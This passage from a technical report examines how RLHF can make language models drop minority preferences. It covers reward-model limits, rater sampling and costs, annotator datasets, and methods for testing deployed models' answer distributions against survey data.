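Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on simulated people who chose phrases to describe their personality. Two groups, each 30% of the population, had exactly opposite personalities, and each person made one choice. An algorithm sorted the people into types and trained a policy for each type. With three-way choices, the best policy for each of the opposed groups predicted preferences correctly 58.4% of the time. With pairs, the figures were 51.5% and 55.0%, compared with 50% for guessing. For the remaining 40% of people, accuracy was slightly lower with three-way choices (63.4%) than with pairs (65.1%).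 Policies trained with the true group labels and plenty of data scored between 71% and 77%, so the algorithm still recovered much less than can in theory be learned from three-way choices.

### Limits on the share of favourites

If people have fixed rankings and always vote according to them, anonymous pairs still limit how many people can have each answer as their favourite. Kim and colleagues prove that the share of people whose favourite is a given answer cannot exceed that answer's lowest win rate against any alternative. For example, people whose favourite is tea choose it in every comparison that includes it, so tea's win rate can never fall below their share of the population.

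Suppose people prefer coffee to tea by 60% to 40%, prefer coffee to juice by the same margin, and split evenly between tea and juice. Coffee can be the favourite of at most 60% of people, and tea and juice of at most 40% each. Tea and juice together are therefore the favourites of at most 80%, so coffee must be the favourite of at least 20%.

These limits cannot be any tighter. The three populations below all produce exactly the same win rates.

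| Ranking, best to worst | Population X | Population Y | Population Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, tea, juice | 30% | 10% | 50% |
| Coffee, juice, tea | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Tea, coffee, juice | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Tea, juice, coffee | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Juice, coffee, tea | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Juice, tea, coffee | 20% | 0% | 40% |
| **Favourites: coffee / tea / juice** | **60 / 20 / 20%** | **20 / 40 / 40%** | **60 / 0 / 40%** |

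A policy that recommended coffee in less than 1% of its answers would show preference collapse in any population with these win rates, because coffee is the favourite of at least 20% of people in all of them. But a policy that never recommended tea would drop the favourite of 40% of people in population Y and of nobody in population Z. Pairwise comparisons can't distinguish these two populations, but asking people to pick their favourite of the three would.

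The limits are more useful when all but two of the answers are unpopular. If coffee beats tea by 70% to 30% and juice wins only 5% of its comparisons with coffee, between 25% and 30% of people must like tea best. In the earlier example, where 55% ranked coffee first, 45% tea and nobody water, the lowest win rates are also 55%, 45% and 0%. These add up to 100%, so the comparisons determine the shares exactly, even though the Bradley–Terry model fitted to them scored tea above coffee.

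The limits become loose when there are many answers. Kim and colleagues used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, and the upper limit on a film's share averaged 18.9%. The true shares must average 5%, so the limits are nearly four times too high on average, though the paper calls them meaningfully tight. It also proves that no method based on pairs can guarantee every answer more than 2/M of its true share in every population, where M is the number of answers, so the most a method could guarantee each of 20 films is 10% of its true share.

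Unlike fitted rewards, these limits do not depend on how often each pair appears in the data. Shirali and colleagues examined 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, using rewards estimated from people's answers. For 306 of them, changing how often each option appeared as the alternative could change the ranking by Borda count, which is the ranking Bradley–Terry rewards produce. The change affected the top-ranked option on 136 questions.

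### Majority cycles

Majority preferences sometimes have no consistent order. Suppose a third of people rank coffee first, tea second and juice last. Another third rank tea first, juice second and coffee last, and the remaining third rank juice first, coffee second and tea last. Two-thirds of people then prefer coffee to tea, two-thirds prefer tea to juice, and two-thirds prefer juice to coffee.

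No reward function can represent this cycle, because coffee would need a higher reward than tea, tea higher than juice, and juice higher than coffee. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same reward and predicts an even split on every pair. A reward function can match the majority's choice on every pair only if those choices contain no cycles.

The Luce model is a standard model in which people's rankings are partly random. Under it, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of possible answers grows. A language model has an enormous number of possible answers to any prompt, so under the Luce model there is almost never a reward function that represents everyone's preferences.

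This matters less for a test with only a few answer classes. A cycle among millions of possible answers may not include coffee or tea, and it might involve only three wordings of the same suggestion. Real rankings may also be less random than in the model, since most people would rank fluent answers above nonsense. A tester with three or four classes can check the win rates for a cycle.

If everyone followed the same Bradley–Terry model, cycles would be impossible, so a cycle that persists in a large sample is evidence that people differ or that their choices do not follow fixed rewards. In the example, each drink's lowest win rate is one-third. If people vote according to fixed rankings, no drink can be the favourite of more than a third of them, and the three shares must add up to 100%, so each drink is the favourite of exactly a third. The votes determine the shares in this case, but the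 reward model discards the information needed to work them out. Methods that train on win rates instead of rewards can respond to such a cycle by mixing several answers.

### Assumptions that real data may break

Asking twice assumes that people answer independently each time. Someone who remembers their first answer may repeat it to seem consistent. In the changeable population, 42% of people should change their answer. If half of them repeated their first answer instead, only 21% would change, and the estimate of τ would be 0.42 instead of zero. Waiting longer between questions reduces this problem but gives people time to really change their minds, which makes stable disagreement look smaller.

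The theory also assumes that people with no preference choose as if tossing a fair coin. Some may just click whichever answer comes first. If coffee always came first, they would all appear to prefer it, and asking again in the same order would make this look like a stable preference. Randomising the order separately each time makes their choices behave like coin tosses again. Other habits, such as choosing the longer answer, are harder to remove because length is part of the answer. Saravanan and colleagues point out that τ includes every stable difference between people, so it may reflect different readings of the instructions as well as different values. α does not distinguish between ties, refusals and pairs of answers that a person cannot compare.

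Random mistakes undermine the limits from Kim and colleagues. Suppose tea is everyone's favourite, but people click the wrong answer 10% of the time. Tea's win rate is then 90%, so the method would give an upper limit of 90% for the share of people whose favourite is tea. The method also assumes that each person votes consistently, so it cannot detect when people's preferences change. With two answers and 30% of votes for tea, it would put the share who prefer tea at exactly 30%.

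Three-way choices can reveal a minority preference only if people's tastes don't affect which answers they see. This is plausible when prompts are randomly assigned to annotators, but it may not hold for data from a deployed product, where users write their own prompts. Tea drinkers probably ask about tea more often than other people do.

All these results assume that the tester knows the win rate for each pair. In a dataset with one vote per pair, the tester has to estimate that rate from votes on other pairs, using a model that may itself have lost the minority preference.

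## Who has to be asked, and how many of them?

Even datasets in which several people rate the same pair of answers often have only three to five raters per pair, which is too few to find a small minority. If 10% of people prefer tea and 90% prefer coffee, five raters picked at random will all prefer coffee 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and the data will then show no preference for tea. A tester needs 29 raters for a 95% chance of including at least one tea drinker.

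### How many raters does a prompt need?

A single vote for tea is weak evidence, because raters sometimes click the wrong answer. If they do so 5% of the time, tea gets about 5% of the votes even when nobody prefers it. To distinguish a 10% share of the votes from that 5%, the tester needs roughly

n = [(1.645 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.84 × √(0.10 × 0.90)) / (0.10 − 0.05)]² ≈ 150

raters. The 1.645 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the larger share. The square roots measure how much a single vote varies under each share, and the denominator is the gap between the shares.

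The 10% here is tea's share of the votes, including mistakes. If 10% of people really prefer tea and everyone misclicks 5% of the time, tea gets 14% of the votes and about 50 raters are enough. In both cases the tester has to know the error rate. Pairs in which one answer is obviously better can help to estimate it.

Testing many prompts makes false alarms a bigger problem. Among 2,000 prompts on which nobody prefers the second answer, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 100. Lowering the rate to 0.1% would reduce that to about two, but would require about 340 raters per prompt instead of 150.

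The next table shows what different sample sizes would cost for 2,000 prompts, assuming one minute per judgement and wages of $28 an hour. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports wages of $28 to $90 an hour for Meta's Community Alignment dataset.

| Raters per prompt | Chance of missing a 10% minority | Typical error in estimating a 30% share | Judgements | Wages |
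|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 20 points | 10,000 | $4,700 |
| 10 | 35% | 14 points | 20,000 | $9,300 |
| 29 | 5% | 9 points | 58,000 | $27,000 |
| 150 | almost zero | 4 points | 300,000 | $140,000 |

At $90 an hour, 150 raters per prompt would cost $450,000. This is a lot to spend on a test, but not a large sum for a developer. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, puts a smaller contract for training comparisons at about $500,000. He adds that developers want comparisons between answers from the model they are training, so they have to keep buying new data. A survey about coffee and tea does not depend on a model, so a tester can reuse its results until people's preferences change.

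### Pooling votes across prompts

Pooling votes across prompts can reduce the number of votes needed, depending on what the tester wants to know. With one vote on each of 2,000 prompts, a tester can estimate how often people reject the answer the reward model scores higher, to within about 1.3 percentage points if the rate is 10%. But this overall rate doesn't show whether the rejections come from a minority on every prompt or from everyone on a few prompts.

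Pooling each person's votes is more useful for finding a group. Suppose each rater compares 20 pairs of recipes, one with meat and one without. A meat eater who misclicks 5% of the time has about a 0.3% chance of choosing five or more vegetarian recipes, while a vegetarian with the same error rate would choose about 19. Misclicks therefore hardly matter, and 29 people making 580 choices in total would probably be enough to find a vegetarian. Testing the 20 pairs separately, with 150 raters per pair, would take 3,000 choices. Pooling needs fewer choices only if all 20 pairs test the same preference and mistakes are independent, which is another reason to randomise the order of the answers.

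A third approach uses a model to pool votes across comments. Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, studied classifiers that predict how annotators will divide over the severity of bullying comments on Instagram. They corrected a classifier's predictions with a formula that has only 12 adjustable numbers. Fitting those numbers to one label per comment worked almost as well as fitting them to all five labels, because thousands of comments contributed to each number.

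This assumes that the classifier makes similar errors on different comments. If it doesn't detect that a particular comment is divisive, a general correction won't reveal the disagreement. On two other datasets, one about irony and one about abuse, the formula did no better than temperature scaling, which adjusts only the classifier's overall confidence.

### Five votes are themselves a sample

Even a perfect model of people's preferences would not match the votes of five raters. If people split 70 to 30 between coffee and tea, five votes can't reproduce that split, because each option's share must be a multiple of 20%. All five raters choose coffee 17% of the time, and the share of votes for tea typically differs from 30% by about 20 points.

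Bisharat and colleagues estimated the size of this effect on 9,553 comments, each labeled by five annotators. All five chose the same severity for only 4.1% of the comments. The researchers used the Brier score to compare each model's predictions with the share of annotators who chose each severity. In a simulation, a model that predicted exactly how the whole pool of annotators would split still had an average error of 0.069, which the researchers call the sampling-noise floor. A model trained on the annotators' shares had an error of 0.137 after its predictions were corrected, so about half of its apparent error came from the small number of votes.

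The floor may also partly explain why the models had errors of 0.32 to 0.34 on unanimous comments but only 0.06 to 0.07 on comments that split annotators three to two. Bisharat and colleagues attribute this to the models rarely predicting near-certainty, but some of the votes were probably unanimous by chance. If a pool of annotators is split 80 to 20, five drawn from it will all agree about a third of the time, and a model that correctly predicts 80 to 20 will then look wrong.

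A tester who compares a reward model with small groups of raters needs to know how large a gap chance alone would produce. The tester can estimate this by recruiting two separate groups for the same prompts and measuring how far apart their votes are.

### Datasets that identify their raters

PRISM, DICES and Community Alignment all record which rater gave each judgement, but they suit different tests.

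For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people through Prolific, an online research panel. Participants had 8,011 conversations with 21 language models on topics of their choice, and rated the responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers matched the British and American samples to simplified census data on age, ethnicity and gender. For the rest of the world, they ran 33 national studies with quotas that gave each region a similar number of people.

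Each rating in PRISM links to a profile of the person who gave it. But participants wrote their own prompts, so each prompt has only one rater. PRISM can therefore show how one person's preferences carry over from one conversation to another, but not what share of people prefer one answer over another for a given prompt.

*DICES Dataset* (2023) introduces conversations between people and a chatbot, with safety ratings from a demographically diverse group. The larger part has 990 conversations and 173 raters from the United States and India, with an average of 72 responses per question, according to *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark that uses the data. In the smaller part, 123 people each rated all 350 conversations, as Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) report in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*. With 123 ratings per conversation, a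 30% share can be estimated with a typical error of 4 points. However, the raters judged whether a response was safe, rather than choosing between two acceptable answers.

Community Alignment is closer to what a test for preference collapse needs. It has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and two-thirds of them are not in English. For each comparison, a person chose a favourite from four responses. The median rater made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM, and 2,582 prompts have at least ten raters. But ten raters would still include nobody from a 10% minority about a third of the time. The raters came from a data-labelling platform, and only a subset of 2,215 is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

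Zhang, Milli and colleagues commissioned a separate survey of 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples from the same five countries. Each person answered 20 of 60 prompts, which gives about 5,000 choices per prompt. The same 300,000 choices could have covered 2,000 prompts with 150 raters each. Concentrating them on 60 prompts makes it possible to find small minorities in each country, but only on those prompts.

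Raters cannot show a preference for an answer they are never offered, however many raters there are. Developers usually sample the candidate answers from language models, and these answers may all express similar values. Zhang, Milli and colleagues sampled sets of four responses from each of 21 models and used GPT-4o to classify the values they expressed. On average, only 15% of the sets included a response that leaned towards traditional values. When the researchers asked a model to write four responses together that represented diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. A tester can avoid the problem by writing an answer for each side.

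### Who is missing

People who don't speak English are missing from much of the public preference data. All the comparisons in Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset are in English, and they come from 115 unidentified annotators. PRISM includes people born in 75 countries, but all were English-speaking adults. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is disproportionately White, Western and educated. Community Alignment adds speakers of four other languages, but includes no country in Africa, the Middle East or East Asia.

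Online recruitment also excludes people. Xu and colleagues, who used Prolific to collect ratings of conversations between doctors and patients, warn that its users tend to be younger, more educated and more comfortable with technology than the general population. Even less is known about the people who produce commercial data. Lambert writes that professional workforces produce the data for the most popular models, and that questions about who these workers are and how their workplace affects their choices are largely unanswered.

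If a group is underrepresented, the tester can give its members' votes more weight, but this makes the result less precise. Suppose people over 60 make up 25% of the population but only 5% of a sample of 150. Each of their votes then needs five times its original weight, and the weighted sample is only about as precise as a random sample of 81. If nobody over 60 took part, weighting can't recover their preferences.

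### Do demographic labels find the minorities that matter?

Demographic labels help a tester check who is missing, but they may not identify the people who hold a minority preference. Suppose 10% of people prefer tea, and half of them are among the 20% of the population who are over 60. Then 25% of people over 60 prefer tea, compared with about 6% of everyone else. Age is a useful clue, but a tester who assumed that everyone over 60 prefers tea would be wrong about three-quarters of them.

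Xu and colleagues tested whether demographics help predict individual ratings. Their model contains several small networks, called experts. For each prediction, it selects two or three of them based on the text and the rater's identity and demographics. On a dataset of toxicity ratings from 17,172 people, it predicted ratings more accurately than the alternatives for every demographic group. On the DICES safety ratings, where demographics predicted little, a fine-tuned language model did better.

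The successes can't all be credited to demographics. The model also learned each rater's individual habits, and between 40% and 92% of raters, depending on the dataset, appeared in both the training and test data. Those habits may have contributed more to the successes than demographics did.

Other evidence points to large differences within groups. In all five countries that Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed, substantial numbers of people favoured each of the four combinations of traditional or secular values with an emphasis on security or self-expression. So a person's country is a poor guide to which answer they would choose. More detailed labels soon leave very few people in each group. The 123 raters in the smaller part of DICES have 48 different combinations of gender, race, age and education, an average of fewer than three people per combination.

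Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, argue that recruiting more people from a group is not enough to align models with it. They had four small open models judge harmful or offensive posts, and built a profile of each model from cases where its label matched no annotator's. They compared these profiles with those of annotators from an offensiveness dataset. If group membership made no difference, about 25% of each group would be in the quarter of annotators most similar to the model. For men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa, the figure was about 21% to 22% when the model profiles came from other datasets. This was the lowest figure among ten groups, even though the group was the largest, with 169 people.

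This is weak evidence of a real difference. In a group of 169, chance typically moves the figure by about 3 points, and the lowest of ten groups would probably be below 25% even if there were no real difference. The result was similar for all four models, but these results are not independent because each comparison used the same 169 people. When the profiles came from the same dataset as the annotators, the least similar group differed between models. We also can't learn much from the group's size about whether recruitment works, because the researchers did not train the models on these annotators' labels. A sample of 169 people is still much better than 20 for measuring the group's own preferences.

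A tester with enough answers per person can instead group raters by their choices, and then check whether the groups differ in age, country or anything else. This could find vegetarians without asking about diet. But clustering algorithms will divide almost any set of raters into groups, so the tester should check that the groups also predict choices not used to form them.

### Rating habits and working conditions

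Some differences between raters look like minority preferences but come from how people use the rating scale. Raj modelled each PRISM rater's scores with an offset, which measures how generous the rater is overall, and a slope, which measures how strongly the rater's scores respond to the reward. Adjusting for both reduced the error in predicting scores by 8.6%, from 25.5 to 23.3 points on a 100-point scale. Adjusting for the offsets alone reduced it by 7.5%, so most of the improvement came from accounting for differences in generosity. Of six demographic characteristics, including age, education and politics, only gender had a statistically clear relationship with the offsets, and it explained just 1.8% of their variation.

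Some raters give higher scores than others, which can distort a comparison between coffee and tea if strict raters happen to see most of the tea answers. Comparing scores from the same rater removes this effect. But in safety ratings, strictness can itself be an opinion, because someone who calls more responses unsafe may accept less risk.

Correcting for rating habits can also hide unusual people. Raj's method pulls each rater's offset towards the average, and pulls harder when the rater has given few ratings. The weight on the rater's own estimate is

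variance between raters / (variance between raters + sampling variance of the estimate)

If the two variances are equal, the method treats a rater who seems 20 points stricter than average as only 10 points stricter. It made predictions worse for 28% of raters. If people from underrepresented groups have given fewer ratings, the method pulls its estimates of them further toward the average. Raj recommends checking the effect on minority raters when rare views matter.

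A rater's momentary state could have a similar effect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stress or distressing work may change what raters prefer, for example by making emotionally validating answers more attractive. They propose an audit protocol and a pilot study, but have no data of their own showing that this happens. They note that most public evidence of strain among annotators comes from content moderation and safety labelling rather than from ranking ordinary answers.

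The statistical argument is sound, though. Random changes in mood average out over many raters, but a shift that many of them share does not. Suppose 10% of rested raters and 40% of stressed raters prefer the more emotional answer. If half the labels come from stressed raters, the emotional answer gets 25% of the votes however many people take part. Shared conditions can also make raters' votes less independent. With a correlation of just 0.05 between any two raters, 150 votes are about as informative as 18 independent ones. Repeating some comparisons under different working conditions would help measure the effect.

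### Legal limits on sensitive data

European law restricts collecting some of the data about raters that testers might want. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits processing personal data that reveals ethnic origin, religious beliefs or political opinions, among other things, but allows exceptions such as explicit consent. Grouping raters by their choices does not necessarily avoid the restriction, because a rater's preferred answer about abortion may reveal their religion or politics.

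Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, contains a separate exception. It allows providers of high-risk AI systems to process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, if other data would not be enough and they follow safeguards such as restricting access and deleting the data afterwards. In that version, the exception does not cover independent testers or systems outside the high-risk category. The EU amended the Act in 2026, so anyone who wants to rely on the exception should check the current wording.

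Consent is the more familiar route for research. Kirk and colleagues obtained informed consent for PRISM and let participants answer "Prefer not to say" to the demographic questions. But people who fear discrimination may be less willing to disclose their religion or ethnicity, so the missing answers may come disproportionately from the minorities the tester is trying to find.

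## How can a deployed model be tested from its outputs alone?

A tester without access to a model's reward model or token probabilities can still compare its answers with people's survey responses. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) was an early comparison of models with survey respondents. It introduced OpinionQA, a set of questions built from Pew Research Center surveys, but it measured the models' opinions from token probabilities, which a closed service may not provide.

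### Collecting the answers

The tester follows four steps:

1. Choose questions for which a survey has already measured how people divide, and set the thresholds for collapse.
2. Ask the model each question several hundred times, in a new conversation each time and with any memory feature turned off. Otherwise, earlier answers could influence later ones.
3. Sort the responses into answer classes, with separate classes for refusals and unclear responses.
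4. Compare the share of each class with the survey.

With 60 questions and 300 responses to each, the tester has 18,000 responses to sort. The survey should be recent and cover the people whose preferences matter for the test. If people answered in 2019, a gap between their answers and the model's may partly reflect a change in public opinion.

If the question has no fixed list of options, the tester also has to group the answers into classes. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) used questions from the game show *Family Feud*, such as "Besides books, name something people read", which 100 people had answered. Jo generated 100 answers to each question with Llama-3.2 1B Instruct and grouped those with similar meanings, such as "umbrella" and "parasol". On about 30% of the questions, none of the model's answers matched any of the people's. The model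 is very small, so the mismatch may reflect limited ability rather than lost preferences.

### When an answer never appears

Suppose none of 300 responses recommends tea. If tea's true share were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the share is below about 1%. When no response recommends tea, this upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of responses, so lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000 responses. If three of the 300 responses do recommend tea, the limit rises to 2.6%.

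Only responses that make a choice count towards this limit. If the model declines to choose in 285 responses and recommends coffee in the other 15, tea could still account for up to 18% of its recommendations.

Sorting errors can hide a collapse. If a model recommends coffee in all 300 responses, a classifier that mislabels 2% of coffee recommendations as tea would still count about six tea recommendations. The tester would then estimate tea's share at 2% and conclude that the preference had survived.

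Language models often do the sorting, and they can make many more errors than this. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, used one to match free-text responses to survey options. It agreed with a human annotator on 74% of 200 responses. Among the 146 responses that both matched to an option, they chose the same one 81% of the time. That level of agreement may be enough to estimate a share of 30%, but not to tell 1% from zero.

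Rare classes are easy to check by hand. The classifier will label only a few responses as tea, so a person can read all of them, plus a random sample of the rest to estimate how many tea recommendations it missed. Missed recommendations matter less here, because missing one in ten raises the upper limit only from 1% to about 1.1%.

### Measuring the distance from people's answers

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares:

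TVD = ½ × Σ |people's share − model's share|

The distance runs from 0, when the shares are identical, to 1, when people and the model have no answers in common. If 70% of people prefer coffee and 30% prefer tea, and the model recommends coffee 99% of the time and tea 1%, the distance is ½ × (0.29 + 0.29) = 0.29. This is also the smallest share of the model's answers that would have to change to match people's preferences.

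Total variation distance ignores the order of the options. But on a question with answers from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose", confusing the two extremes is a bigger error than confusing two neighbouring options. Wasserstein distance accounts for this. It multiplies each share of answers that has to move, to turn one distribution into the other, by the number of steps it moves, and takes the smallest total over all possible sets of moves.

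The table compares three invented models with people's answers to a question about a policy.

| | Strongly support | Support | Oppose | Strongly oppose | Total variation | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | – | – |
| Model A | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0% | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Model B | 50% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Model C | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.20 | 0.50 |

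Model A gives the strong opponents' answer a zero share, but its total variation distance from people's answers is the same as that of Model B, which retains every answer. Model C is the furthest from people's answers on both measures, although it gives every answer a substantial share. These distances are useful for comparing models, but detecting preference collapse requires checking the share of each answer.

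Averages can also hide a model's failure to reproduce the variation in people's responses. *Beyond Averages* (2026) compared repeated model responses with people's responses in a purchasing study. The models reproduced fairly well how preferences changed between experimental conditions, but not the variation or extremes in the quantities people bought.

KL divergence can become infinite if the model never gives an answer that some people choose, so *SimBench* uses total variation distance instead. But chance also affects total variation distance. A model that matched the people in the table perfectly would still have an average distance of about 0.07 with 100 responses, or 0.04 with 300.

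### Stating people's preferences and reproducing them

The easier test of asking what percentage of people prefer tea measures the model's knowledge of people's preferences, not what it recommends. A model could correctly state that 30% of people prefer tea and still recommend coffee every time.

Grief-Albert and colleagues tested both abilities on three open base models and their post-trained versions. They used 59 four-option questions from a 2019 Pew survey about economic inequality. The models answered for the American public as a whole and for six groups: Democrats, Republicans, very liberal people, very conservative people, Protestants and people with high incomes.

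For the stated distribution, each model was given the options and estimated the percentage of people who would choose each one. For the sampled distribution, it played a survey participant and answered each question 100 times in its own words, without being given the options. The table gives each distribution's total variation distance from people's answers, averaged over the public and the six groups.

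| Model pair | Stated, base | Stated, post-trained | Sampled, base | Sampled, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.236 | 0.213 | 0.263 | 0.458 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.278 | 0.285 | 0.248 | 0.372 |
| Olmo-3-32B | 0.223 | 0.185 | 0.274 | 0.427 |

The post-trained models stated the distribution better in two of the three pairs and about as well in the third. But the base models' sampled answers were closer to people's in all three pairs and for every group. Wasserstein distance gave the same result. For Olmo-3-32B's sampled answers, for example, the distance was 0.443 for the base model and 0.643 for the post-trained one.

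When the post-trained Olmo-3-32B estimated the opinions of the American public, its stated distribution was 0.170 away from the survey results, but its sampled answers were 0.429 away. An accurate stated distribution therefore doesn't rule out preference collapse.

However, the base models' sampled answers were about as far from public opinion as an even spread over the four options would have been. Their distances from the public as a whole were between 0.236 and 0.253, compared with 0.251 for an even spread. Some of the spread in their answers may also come from sorting errors or incoherent text. But their Wasserstein distances were about 0.39 to 0.40, compared with 0.547 for an even spread, so their answers did contain some information about people's opinions.

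The experiment also didn't measure the post-trained models' default answers. For the public as a whole, the instructions asked for responses that "reflect the full range of American opinion", and the researchers raised the temperature, a setting that makes sampling more random, to 1.5. The answers were still repetitive, with pairs of responses from the post-trained models sharing 8 to 14 times as many of their two-word sequences as pairs from the base models. But the published distances don't show how many options had a share near zero, which a test for preference collapse would report.

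*SimBench* found a similar gap by reading the distribution in two ways, from the model's token probabilities and from percentages the model stated. It covers 20 datasets of human responses, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas and economic choices. For every instruction-tuned model in this comparison, the stated percentages were closer to people's answers than the token probabilities were. In many cases, the token probabilities were further from people's answers than an even spread across the options.

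*Speak vs. Know* (2026) explains that the gap arises because nothing ties the percentages a model writes as text to the token probabilities that determine its own answer. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) also concludes that instruction-tuned models describe a distribution in one response more easily than they reproduce it across many.

A tester can prompt the model to estimate what share of people prefer each option, then prompt it repeatedly for a recommendation on the same question and compare the results. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) makes this kind of comparison with simulated survey respondents. If the model estimates that 30% of people prefer tea but recommends it in none of 300 responses, a lack of information about people's preferences does not explain the omission.

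A commercial model can look better when judged by its stated distribution than by its own answers. In the experiment by Grief-Albert and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had the lowest average distance of any model, 0.142. They tested only its stated distribution, so the result does not show whether its own answers leave out minority views.

### Where instruction tuning helps and where it hurts

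Post-training can appear to help or hurt depending on which questions are used. *SimBench* compares 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions and groups the questions by how much people disagree. It measures disagreement with normalised entropy, which is the entropy of people's answers divided by the highest value possible for that number of options. This is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when people split evenly across the options. With two options, a 90 to 10 split has a normalised entropy of 0.47, a 76 to 24 split about 0.80, and a 70 to 30 split 0.88.

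On the benchmark, a model scores 100 if it matches people exactly and 0 if it does no better than an even spread. On questions where people largely agreed, instruction tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank as disagreement grew, disappeared at an entropy of around 0.8, and turned into a loss on the most divided questions. The correlation between entropy and the change in score was −0.942, but it was calculated from averages over groups of questions, so individual questions probably follow the trend less closely.

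A higher score on the less divided questions doesn't mean that tuning preserved minority preferences. Suppose 90% of people prefer coffee and 10% prefer tea. A base model that recommends coffee 65% of the time and tea 35% has a total variation distance of 0.25 from those preferences. A tuned model that always recommends coffee has a distance of only 0.10, so it matches the population better even though it never recommends tea.

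The crossover at 0.8 also does not directly measure what the models would answer, because *SimBench* read the base models' distributions from token probabilities but asked the tuned models to state percentages. Some of the difference may therefore come from the method. The tuned models' token probabilities performed so badly that using token probabilities for both would probably have favoured the base models more.

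A statistical analysis in the same paper estimates that tuning adds 6.46 points through a direct effect, probably better instruction-following, and removes 1.74 points by narrowing the distributions. The net effect is positive, so a developer who looked only at the average score could miss the damage on questions where people disagree. A tester should report results separately for each level of disagreement.

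Even the best models in *SimBench* often did worse than an even spread of answers on questions about conspiracy beliefs, manipulative attitudes and humour. A test with only ordinary policy questions would miss these failures.

### Missing by default or out of reach?

Dierking and colleagues studied how training can narrow a model's default answers and also damage its steerability, which is its ability to take up another perspective on request. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or keep it flexible. Each question has two answers, on opposite sides of one of six cultural dimensions, such as individualism versus collectivism. For each dimension, they trained one copy of a model towards each side, making 12 runs per model. They used supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, and repeated the experiment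 with RLHF on Llama-3.1 and DPO on GPT-4.1 mini.

They then tested the models on questions they had left out of training. The default test used a neutral prompt. The steering test described one side and told the model to answer accordingly, and a model passed a question only if it followed the instructions for both sides. A third test asked the model which answer expressed a given side. The table shows the average results for Llama-3.1 with supervised fine-tuning. The last column shows results after a further round of training, in which the model only practised recognising which answer expressed which side.

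| Multiple-choice test | Before training | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows instructions for both sides | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |

One-sided training changed the default and almost eliminated steerability. Recognition training restored steerability but left the new default mostly in place, so the two can change separately. But the recognition and steering prompts were similar, so some of the recovery may come from practice on a closely related task.

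The same models could still argue for the side opposed by training when they answered in their own words, although they almost never picked it from two options. A language model rated each free-text answer from 1 to 7, where 4 was balanced and 7 fully expressed the requested side. When the instructions asked for the side opposed by training, the average score fell only from 6.28 to 5.12. A tester who relied on multiple choice would have concluded that the models could not express the opposing view.

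These results come from training that deliberately favoured one side, so they do not show how steerable deployed models are. The default test counts the questions on which the trained side is more likely, so a probability of 51% counts the same as 99%. A result of 100% therefore does not show that the other side's probability was near zero.

The RLHF runs included simulated disagreement between annotators. With the weakest penalty, equivalent to β = 0.001 in this report's notation, the trained side was the default on 92% of questions when all the labels favoured it, 93% when 75% did, and 70% when 55% did. So a 25% minority in the labels made no visible difference to the default. These figures are less reliable because the models trained on unanimous labels put less than half of their first-token probability on the two answer letters, and the test excluded the remaining probability.

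Dierking and colleagues also repeated the fine-tuning experiment with Pew questions on which two groups had opposing majorities. Even before training, Llama-3.1 favoured the position of very liberal Democrats over that of very conservative Republicans on 82% of the political questions, and it followed steering instructions for both groups on only 46%. One-sided training reduced the 46% to 31%.

An outsider can test steerability with three versions of each prompt. The first is neutral, the second adds a relevant fact about the user, such as "I don't enjoy coffee", and the third explicitly asks for an answer that suits people who prefer tea. The tester should run both these versions and the reverse ones for coffee, because a model that always recommends coffee would pass the coffee versions without responding to the user. If only the explicit request produces tea, the model can still serve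 that preference, but only for people who know to ask.

Describing people's backgrounds in the prompt can also bring out views that a model's default answers omit. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) generated several perspectives for each of many demographic groups, added them to the prompt one at a time, and averaged the resulting answer probabilities. For all four open models tested, this brought the distribution closer to survey results than naming only the country did. But the perspectives may already have contained the opinions the models then chose, and the result doesn't show that an ordinary user would receive this wider range of answers.

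### Conditions that can change the result

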